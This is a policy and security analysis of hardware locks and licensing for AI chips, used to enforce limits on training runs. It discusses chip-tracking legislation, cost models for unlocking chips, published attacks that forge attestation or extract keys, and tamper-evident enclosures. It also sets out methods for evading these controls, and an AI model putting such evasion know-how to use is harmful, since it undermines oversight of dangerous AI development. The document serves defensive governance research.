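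The text that followed, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. The next day, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026) that the bill would require companies to track chips closely to prevent smuggling. The report doesn't name the Chip Security Act, but the requirement matches the Act's purpose, and congressional leaders had already agreed to include the Act. Some form of it therefore seems to be in the bill, though the details could differ from the March version.

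Other provisions would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months and have Commerce license remote access to AI chips. Faisal says the export ban applies to China and other countries of concern. The remote-access provision would let Commerce deny remote use of a chip without touching the chip, as a cloud provider does when it closes an account, but it could not stop an owner from using hardware already on site.

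The bill could come to a vote within days of its publication. Vice President Vance backed tougher measures on December 7. Al Bayan reported that President Trump, who had argued against cutting China off from U.S. technology completely, might oppose the chip provisions.

### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" are fair, since no government has run location checks on this scale. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the March text allows Commerce to choose inspections instead and requires only what is practicable.

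Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored the Act, said in November that Nvidia's experts had privately disagreed with the association. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in the interview that Newsroom America summarized, that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the conversation.

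Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection isn't strong evidence on its own. But it fits with Fleet Intelligence and CSET's conclusion that location verification is feasible though not trivial. The industry may have objected to the cost and liability as much as to the engineering. Saying a check is possible is also different from promising it would defeat a smuggler who had extracted a chip's key.

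Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect. This is much closer to the locks that Petrie designed. A single check when a chip first connects would do little to stop it from later joining a forbidden training run, so the bill's effect would depend on whether the license expires and what the chip does without one.

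## Could a well-resourced state break the lock?

A state with locked AI chips in its own laboratories could probably break the lock on some of them. Petrie and Aarne judge in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that governments can likely defeat even the best tamper-proof casings sold today. But training a large model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so how well a lock would hold depends mostly on whether the attacker has to start again with each chip.

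### Companies, private groups and states

Ansari divides the likely attackers into companies, well-funded private groups and states. A company that wants to avoid license fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the lock's software, looking for a weak firmware check or a mistake in the licensing code. Current techniques, such as properly enforced secure boot, can in principle counter such attacks. A company also has to keep its staff quiet. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, and expect a company to tamper with only a few chips, or as many as it could plausibly report lost.

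A private group in a permissive country could go further and attack the chips physically. Commercial equipment can infer a chip's secrets from its power use, or disturb its power supply so that a security check returns the wrong result. Ansari doubts that the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design, at 40,000 transistors each, have enough room for defenses against such attacks. This objection is stronger for variants that store secret keys in each block than for blocks that only check signatures, which, as Petrie points out, hold no secret to steal. Signature-only blocks mainly need protection against disturbances, and doubling the size of all 10,000 blocks to make room for it would still use only 1 percent of an H100's transistors.

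States have laboratories that take chips apart to find faults, and the same equipment can probe or alter individual circuits. A state may also know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, or have agents inside the firms that design and make the chips.

A state that pretends to obey an agreement, which Petrie and Aarne call a covert adversary, has to limit how many people and chips it involves. An overt adversary has openly abandoned the agreement, so it can put thousands of specialists on the problem and set up something like a production line for unlocking chips. Refusing licenses instead of launching air strikes would most likely mean facing an overt adversary.

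Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. That is a sensible target for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. It is much too loose for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because the same chips could reach that agreement's limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A thousand chips could do it in a month. To enforce that limit, a lock would have to hold even against an attacker who needed only a thousand chips.

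### What it costs to unlock the next chip

The cost of unlocking N chips is roughly

total cost = F + c × N,

where F is the fixed cost of finding a method and equipping a laboratory, and c is the cost of using the method on each chip. Attacks differ enormously in c. The table groups the main classes of attack by how many chips a single success unlocks.

| Attack | What one success unlocks | What the attacker needs | Main defense |
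|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing a chip so that a check fails | One chip | Specialist equipment and repeated attempts | Many separate checks, and sensors that detect interference |
| Editing a chip's circuits | One chip | A laboratory that can alter tiny features | Thousands of scattered locks beside essential circuits |
| Finding a firmware flaw | Every chip running that version | Skilled programmers | Outside review before release |
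| Stealing the authorizer's signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | Spies or hackers | Several key holders, and separate keys for each batch |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Every chip with the altered circuit | Access to the designer or factory | Audits and close examination of sample chips |
| Breaking the signature method | Every chip that relies on it | A mathematical advance or a quantum computer | Several unrelated methods on each chip |

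Suppose a physical method costs $50 million to develop and $20,000 to apply to each chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $250 million, and unlocking 100,000 would cost $2.05 billion. Suppose instead that a spy agency spends $500 million to steal the signing key, then $10 per chip to forge and load licenses. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then cost $500.1 million, and unlocking 100,000 would cost $501 million. With these invented figures, the physical method is cheaper up to about 22,500 chips, and stealing the key is cheaper beyond that. Unlocking 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft agreement's limit in a month, would cost $70 million by the physical method.

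Failed attempts make physical attacks more expensive. If half of them ruin the chip, each success takes two attempts and destroys one other chip. At $30,000 a chip, the cost of each unlocked chip rises to

2 × $20,000 + $30,000 = $70,000.

Breaking the locks would take time as well as money. Suppose one machine can defeat a lock in a minute. A firmware lock makes its check in one place, so the machine could get through 100,000 chips in 69 days. A chip with 10,000 security blocks, each with its own lock, would take a week, and 100,000 such chips would take about 1,900 years. Even with 1,000 machines, a state would need almost two years. Petrie adds that the features on an advanced chip are too small for the most common editing tools to resolve, and he proposes placing each lock so close to essential circuits that a slip could ruin the chip.

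Ansari concludes that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. That may be right for Petrie's embedded blocks, but it is too confident as a general rule. A government that has spent $3 billion on 100,000 chips might well pay another $2 billion to use them. To put 10,000 chips out of reach of a secret $1 billion project, which is Petrie's main adversary, a lock would have to cost about

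$1 billion ÷ 10,000 = $100,000

per chip to break, more than three times the price of the chip. Nobody has measured this cost for any of the proposed locks, and it would take a test chip and a hostile laboratory to do so.

Attacks that unlock every chip at once need different defenses. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing key, and would give each batch of chips a different key. If a million chips were split evenly into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. Separate keys help only if they are stored in different places, because otherwise a thief could steal all 100 at once.

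Ansari considers a backdoor the most serious threat from states. Factories print the same design onto every chip in a production run, so a flaw hidden in the design would be in all of them, and examining any one closely enough could reveal it. Petrie suggests taking a random sample apart and comparing images of the circuits with the approved design. That comparison would miss a subtle flaw in the approved design itself. Petrie and Aarne worry that if the states under inspection help to develop the lock, one of them might steer the design toward such a flaw, which only its own specialists would know how to use.

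### Attacks on confidential computing

The best evidence on how well such hardware resists attack comes from confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the machine's operator and uses attestation to show that the protection is on. The H100's protections were meant for shared clouds, and Ansari quotes RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

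Nvidia has since extended the system beyond single GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines that also encrypt the fast links between GPUs. The customer checks two signed reports, one from the GPU and one from the Intel processor that manages it, so the system depends on Intel's security as well as Nvidia's.

An attack on the Intel half became public in 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that eavesdrops on the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Built with second-hand parts, it cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They used it to extract an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine whose official status was fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports that made unprotected computers look protected.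 They then ran AI work with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer as their own.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes coverage of an attack that takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attack requires control of the machine's operating system, which would hinder an intruder, but the owner of a forbidden cluster already has that control.

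Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products are supposed to prevent. SC Media reported that neither company plans to issue a fix, and Intel has indicated that no update could change the encryption circuits in its current processors. Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services that rely on confidential computing have responded by accepting only processors in secure locations, but an authorizer can't use that safeguard when the suspected violator owns the building where the chips are kept.

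*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and a similar one, Battering RAM, to one design choice. Whenever the processors write the same data to the same memory address, they encrypt it the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognize repetitions. Intel's older version for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, and it resisted such attacks. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte for the server version, and Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. AI chipmakers would face the same pressure to trade physical security for speed.

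Some attacks need no special equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only method for extracting the seed of the root key with which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors identify themselves. Even if an attacker has to repeat such a method on every processor, a script can automate it. The term c in the cost formula then falls almost to zero, and an attack that works on one chip at a time spreads nearly as easily as a stolen signing key.

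*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software attack that flips bits in the memory of a desktop or workstation GPU. It recovered a private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is about 99 percent. The keys belonged to an encryption method that should resist quantum computers, but this didn't protect them because the attack copied them from memory. The keys were temporary, and the test didn't involve data-center chips.

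None of these attacks unlocked a chip that needed a license. They mainly weaken the proposals by making a chip's reports about itself less believable. An owner with a forged attestation could claim that a cluster was only running finished models while it trained a new one. Evading licenses this way would be harder because each license names a particular chip, so a report borrowed from another chip wouldn't match. The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted was also Intel's rather than the GPU's. Estimates of an attacker's costs can be unreliable too, since the price of one of these attacks fell by a factor of 170.

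Much research on attestation does not address physical attacks. PAL*M, a 2026 scheme for proving facts about large models, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and treats physical attacks as out of scope. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security, but it excludes the case that matters most for a forbidden training run, in which the chips' operator is the attacker.

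### FlexHEG's sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) design, mentioned earlier, would keep the owner's tools away from the AI chip by sealing the chip and its memory in an enclosure with a supervising "guarantee processor". This processor could check the chip's traffic against agreed rules, encrypt that traffic, and block the chip if a license had expired. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on the design.

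The enclosure is tamper-responding. One version has a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties and check for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. If they detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys. It can also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by setting thousands of antifuses spread through its circuits. The enclosure would also make it much harder to eavesdrop on memory traffic, as Chuang and colleagues did, because that traffic would stay inside the box.

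A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged, and in one version the enclosure also reacts if the battery fails. This prevents an attacker from disabling the sensors by letting the battery run out, but a flat battery in a warehouse could then destroy a $30,000 chip. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips, worth $3 million. The designers would keep the alarm separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

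Similar enclosures already protect small security modules, such as those that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the US government's standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM model. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could. They found it difficult to estimate what each further device would cost to break, which is the c in the formula.

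An AI chip is also much harder to seal than a security module because it gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Air cooling requires openings that an attacker could put a probe through. The designers suggest filling the openings with metallized foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass heat to a second loop outside.

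A solid metal wall would have no openings at all. Petrie and colleagues consider copper 2 centimeters thick over a chip that gives off 700 watts through an area of 820 square millimeters. Copper's thermal conductivity is 401 watts per meter per degree, so the inner face would be hotter than the outer one by

(700 × 0.02) ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C.

With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which is tolerable. But the outside would still need cooling to stay at that temperature, and a thick block of copper takes up space in servers that manufacturers pack tightly to keep the cables short.

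Fast links have to cross the wall too, and the guarantee processor has to encrypt what they carry. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbors. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of it would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the traffic to the chip's memory would take 11 percent, which is another reason to put the memory inside the box. Since Nvidia's newer systems already encrypt the links between GPUs, this now looks like less of an obstacle than heat. The guarantee processor would still have to control the encryption keys.

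An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build because it wouldn't have to fit tightly around each chip. But AI chips fail often, and nobody could replace one without opening the enclosure. An attacker would also get more chips from each break-in, so spending $100,000 to break into a sealed rack of 72 would work out at about $1,400 a chip.

The designers' own paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warns that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that very strong physical protection could take several years. The first systems might rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. A prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit was meant as a starting point for other researchers, not as a secure device. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but that date looks out of reach because there is no production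 version as of December 2026.

### Would evidence of tampering be enough?

Ansari argues that a lock need only cost companies and private groups more to break than to obey, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips. Nuclear inspections rely on the same principle, using seals and cameras that reveal interference but don't physically prevent it. A tamper-evident enclosure probably wouldn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip, so engineers could build it sooner and owners would have less to fear from a false alarm.

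Random checks work very well against large-scale tampering. If a state has altered a fraction f of its chips and inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they miss all of the altered ones is about

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the state has altered 10,000 out of 100,000 chips. Inspectors who examined 100 chips would fail to find an altered one only about once in 38,000 tries. If the state had altered only 1,000, which is still enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit in a month, inspectors would find none 37 percent of the time with a sample of 100 and 5 percent with a sample of 300.

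This assumes that inspectors can choose from all the chips and recognize an altered one. A state could keep the altered chips elsewhere and report them broken or lost. It might also defeat the seals, as researchers have apparently done with some Cold War designs. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of the chips in a data center without detection. They would combine several kinds of seal with cameras, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers.

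Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tamper evidence helps only where someone can inspect the chips and where misuse doesn't have to stop immediately. The first condition isn't met if a state has expelled the inspectors. The second may not be met if a training run is fast. 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so inspectors who come every three months would find the broken seals after the model was complete. A state that has already announced what it is doing also wouldn't mind leaving traces.

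Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made cheating riskier through surprise inspections. It is a poor example for their case because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

An enclosure can reveal some tampering remotely. One design derives the chip's secret key from the exact physical properties of the enclosure wall, so cutting the wall destroys the key and the chip can no longer sign its regular messages. The authorizer would notice the missing messages and could refuse the next license. But if the owner opened the enclosure to remove the license check, the refusal would have no effect on that chip. If a state won't admit inspectors, the enclosure itself has to disable the chip, so the authorizer again depends on hardware that states can likely defeat.

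Such a lock could still delay a state. If one machine takes a day to break each chip and the state has 100 such machines, unlocking 100,000 chips takes almost three years. A firmware flaw that opens every chip would cut this to the time it takes to install new software.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI that finds flaws in code and cryptography lowers F, the fixed cost of discovering a method, much more than it lowers c, the cost per chip. An AI system can search firmware continuously, but someone still has to put each chip under a machine to edit its circuits. Better AI therefore makes attacks that unlock every chip at once more likely, and thousands of separate locks help least against those attacks.

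Software can find security flaws automatically without modern AI. Ansari cites a tool that analyzed the protected areas of small embedded processors and automatically rediscovered vulnerabilities that experts had previously found by hand. Those processors are far simpler than an AI chip, but a state that is training a leading model presumably has good AI to search for flaws, and it may have copies of the locked chips to test what it finds.

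Defenders can run the same searches before they release anything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scenario in which AI systems write the software that checks what chips are doing, and at least as much computing power goes to other AI systems that look for mistakes in it. AI can also help prove mathematically that a circuit does what its designers intended. Such proofs are easiest for small systems, so a signature checker of 9,000 gates is a much better candidate than all the firmware on a modern GPU.

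Keeping the lock's design secret may hinder defenders more than a hostile state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Friendly researchers have to work out how it operates from outside, while a hostile government might steal the documents. Publishing the design would give attackers' AI more to read, but it would also let many more defenders search for flaws and let states that distrust the manufacturer check for backdoors themselves.

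Timing favors the attacker because a chip sold in 2028 and used until 2033 has to withstand attacks that use the AI of 2033, although its designers could test it only with the AI of 2028. The designers can fix flaws in firmware after sale if the owner installs the update. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum firmware version for each license, which would force honest owners to update but wouldn't affect an owner who had already used the flaw to bypass licensing. Nobody can change the chip's circuits after sale, so if someone breaks a signature method built into the hardware, the only complete remedy is to replace the chip.

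This makes Petrie's mix of block types more valuable than it might seem, provided the blocks unaffected by the break still controlled enough of the chip's essential circuits. But each extra design would need its own review and would give an attacker's AI another design to search for flaws.

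## What happens as chips are replaced or built without the lock?

A lock built into new chips does not affect chips already in data centers, and a foreign authorizer cannot put one in the chips that a country makes for itself. AI companies are buying hardware so quickly that locked chips could outnumber unlocked ones within a year of going on sale. But a forbidden training run needs only a small share of the world's chips, and that share shrinks as training methods improve.

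### When a hardware lock could arrive

In a January 2024 report, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari, citing that report, adds four years for locked chips to become widespread enough. If firms started in December 2026, the first locked chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

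CNAS wanted the work to begin early for this reason. It pointed out that governments don't have to use a lock as soon as chips have one, so they could require it years before knowing whether they would need it. If firms had begun in January 2024, they would have finished by January 2028 even under the slow estimate.

### Updating the chips already sold

Petrie's 2024 firmware lock could shorten the wait, because manufacturers could deliver it to some chips already in use. The H100 appears to have the security features the lock requires. Petrie found little public documentation of such features in AI chips, so it is hard to say how many older models could support the lock.

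Nvidia's previous generation, the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, is now a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do by the number an H100 can do. Its quarterly estimates add up to about a million A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022, equal to about 320,000 H100-equivalents. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents have been sold since, but 320,000 is still several times what a large training run needs.

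Owners' reluctance to install the update is a bigger obstacle than old hardware. A chip with its original firmware keeps working, so an owner loses nothing right away by ignoring the update. Installing it gives an outside body the power to stop the owner's machines, and a faulty release could stop them by accident.

Petrie would have governments compel the update where they can. Elsewhere, governments could make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Legal compulsion would cover a large share of the world's AI computing power, because 72 percent of the total since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. About 10 percent has gone to China, including chips made there. The approval and warranty incentives are weakest for the owners who worry governments most, because an owner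 of smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and can't count on buying more chips openly.

Attestation would at least show which declared chips had the new firmware. A regulator could then list the rest for inspection, but refusing them licenses would have no effect because they can run without them.

### How quickly unlocked chips become a minority

A simple model shows how fast new purchases would dilute the old stock. Suppose total installed computing power doubles every d months, every new chip has a lock, and nobody updates or retires the old ones. After t months the total has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), while the unlocked part has stayed the same. The unlocked share is therefore

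2^(−t/d).

The total computing power of AI chips now doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This figure measures sales, not the installed stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. A separate Epoch AI estimate, published in November 2026, puts growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. The table also shows the older trend of 3.3-fold annual growth, or a doubling every seven months, and a much slower case.

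| Doubling time | Unlocked after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 9 months | 40% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 18 months | 63% | 40% | 16% |

At the current growth rate, 2.5 percent of computing power would still lack a lock after the four years that Ansari cites. With a doubling time of ten months, the share would be just under 4 percent. Retirements would lower these figures slightly. Epoch AI thinks they have had little effect on the total so far, because chips last several years and most of the stock is new.

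The model's assumption that every new chip has a lock is a demanding one. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, worth 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a fraction u of new computing power has no lock, the unlocked share becomes

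u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/d),

which never falls below u. A lock that only Nvidia installed would leave u at around 0.4, and about 41 percent of the world's computing power would still be unlocked after four years.

Growth could also slow, perhaps because of an international agreement itself, and the old chips would then remain a large part of the stock for longer. Companies are buying chips at this rate partly to train larger models. If an agreement forbade that and the stock then grew by only 20 percent a year, 48 percent of it would still be unlocked after four years.

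The share of chips that are unlocked can also fall without their number falling. The number falls only when chips break or their owners scrap them, and it keeps growing until locked chips go on sale. With a nine-month doubling time, there would be four times as much unlocked computing power as today if the first locked chips arrived in 18 months, and 40 times as much if they arrived in four years.

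### Why a small share can be enough

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. With H100s working at 40 percent of their capacity, it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough for about 700 such runs at once. One run would occupy about 4 percent of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, which had reached about 760,000 H100-equivalents by late May, according to Epoch AI's data.

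Better training methods reduce the number further. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the capability that takes 32,000 H100s today would take

32,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 5,300

a year from now and about 900 after two years. In the same two years, a lock on all new chips would cut the unlocked share to 16 percent, which is a reduction by a factor of six. The number of chips needed would have fallen by a factor of 36.

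A fixed legal limit therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year. At the sixfold rate, a law that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the 2023 US order did, would within a year no longer cover a new model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that the 10²⁵ limit in the EU's AI Act is already obsolete, because developers can now produce openly released models with strong reasoning using a fraction of the computation that earlier ones took.

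An outlaw project might improve more slowly than the leading companies, because those companies keep many of their methods secret and developing new ones takes many experiments. A lock that limited both lawful and unlawful experiments might therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training, which would make the sixfold rate too pessimistic.

The right measure also depends on what the lock is meant to prevent. Governments worried about a rival taking the lead can reasonably watch the unlocked share of computing power, because better algorithms help everyone, and a project with 2.5 percent of the world's total would still be far behind one with most of the rest. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, the relevant number is how many chips it takes to reach that ability. Better algorithms reduce that number, and a lock can't prevent this.

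An owner with a few unlocked chips may not need to train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to work by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 320 H100s could perform in 90 days. Anyone can fine-tune an openly released model, and its developer can't recall it.

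Governments could lower the legal limit every year to keep up. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves some margin. At sixfold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP would buy the capability of today's 10²⁶ run after about two and a half years. Holding the permitted capability constant for five years would mean lowering the limit to

10²⁴ ÷ 6⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

One H100 can do that in less than four days, within one of the week-long licenses in Petrie's example. At that point, refusing licenses to large clusters would no longer enforce the limit. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to stop dangerous small models would also disrupt much harmless research and business.

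### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and neither Washington nor an international authorizer could lock its products without Beijing's consent. Epoch AI expects the company to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The most powerful of them, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

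Much of that output relies on foreign parts. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

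The supply of processors is less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Devoting all of it to Huawei's Ascend AI chips would yield tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories. Chinese output could therefore rise quickly if the memory shortage eased.

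These comparisons with Nvidia are reassuring about the race for the most powerful models, but much less so about a ban. Huawei's output for 2026 is small compared with Nvidia's, but it is still enough for 27 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for three such runs, if they were as efficient as Nvidia's.

One site may already be large enough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips worth about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If its chips worked at 40 percent of their rated speed, it could complete the run in

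10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or 36 days.

Huawei has trouble getting that much out of its chips. Its software is far less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is stronger at connecting chips. It planned to ship a system in late 2026 that links 8,192 of them, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, by early 2028 one such system could do in 90 days what takes 32,000 H100s today, provided the software lets the chips work together efficiently.

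There is little public evidence about which 2026 models developers trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the expensive initial stage or much lighter work afterwards, and Huawei's statement didn't specify which. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports only that Chinese chips are "beginning to power training runs". Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but to be able to train on domestic ones at a higher cost. A government determined to complete a forbidden training run would presumably pay that extra cost.

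If China bought locked chips, an authorizer could still have leverage over much of its computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, calculated that three million exported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, CSET researcher Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn said that Beijing was favoring its own industry despite shortages and might fear relying on technology that others could cut off in a crisis. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

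An off-switch would give Beijing another reason for this policy. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's chip industry. Compulsory locks could have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Keys fixed in silicon

A lock also has to stay secure if the cryptography it was built with is compromised. Petrie's 2025 design hardwires the authorizer's public key into the chip at the factory, so nobody, including the authorizer, can change it later. If a thief steals the matching private key in 2031, chips sold in 2028 will accept the thief's licenses for as long as the chips work. In the firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it, at least on chips whose owners install the update.

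Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, a well-tested method that a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could work out the private key from the public key stored in every chip, without access to the authorizer. Methods meant to resist quantum computers exist, but Petrie noted in 2025 that experts were still reviewing them, so a designer who chose one could permanently build an undiscovered weakness into the chips.

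One kind of block in his proposed mix checks licenses with AES-256, a standard encryption method, using a secret 256-bit key shared with the authorizer instead of public keys. This avoids the known quantum attack on elliptic curves, but it puts a secret on the chip that someone could extract. Giving each block its own key would limit the damage, since extracting one key wouldn't unlock the other blocks. The authorizer would then have to store up to 10,000 keys per chip. For a million chips, that is up to 10 billion keys, or 320 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, which would be easy to store but also easy to steal all at once.

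The turnover model shows roughly how long it would take to replace chips whose cryptography had failed. If someone broke a method on which every lock relied, the unlocked share would jump to 100 percent and begin to fall only when repaired chips went on sale. With a replacement design ready, half of all computing power would be secure again after nine months. If the redesign took two years, manufacturers would keep selling chips with broken locks during that time, and the amount of vulnerable computing power would grow to more than six times what it was on the day of the break. This is another reason to mix several kinds of block from the start.

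A designer could also hardwire several public keys and hold some of the matching private keys in reserve. If the chip required each license to be signed with two of the private keys, stealing one wouldn't be enough to forge a license. But reserve keys wouldn't help if the signature method itself failed.

### Do locks still buy time?

Ansari responds to these problems by arguing that governments have a limited period in which to act. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometers, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. While production remains this concentrated, a few governments can require a lock in nearly every leading chip. Ansari warns that the concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop and deploy the locks.

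The dates in the table support this. They come from applying the nine-month doubling time and the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress to the CNAS estimates, assuming that work starts in December 2026.

| | Fast estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First locked chips | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 |
| Unlocked computing power by then, compared with today | 4 times | 40 times |
| H100s needed to match today's 32,000 | 2,200 | 25 |
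| Locked chips widespread | Mid-2032 | End of 2034 |

The figure of 25 chips probably extrapolates the trend too far, since nobody knows whether algorithms can improve sixfold a year for four more years. But even if they improved only threefold a year, the number would be about 400.

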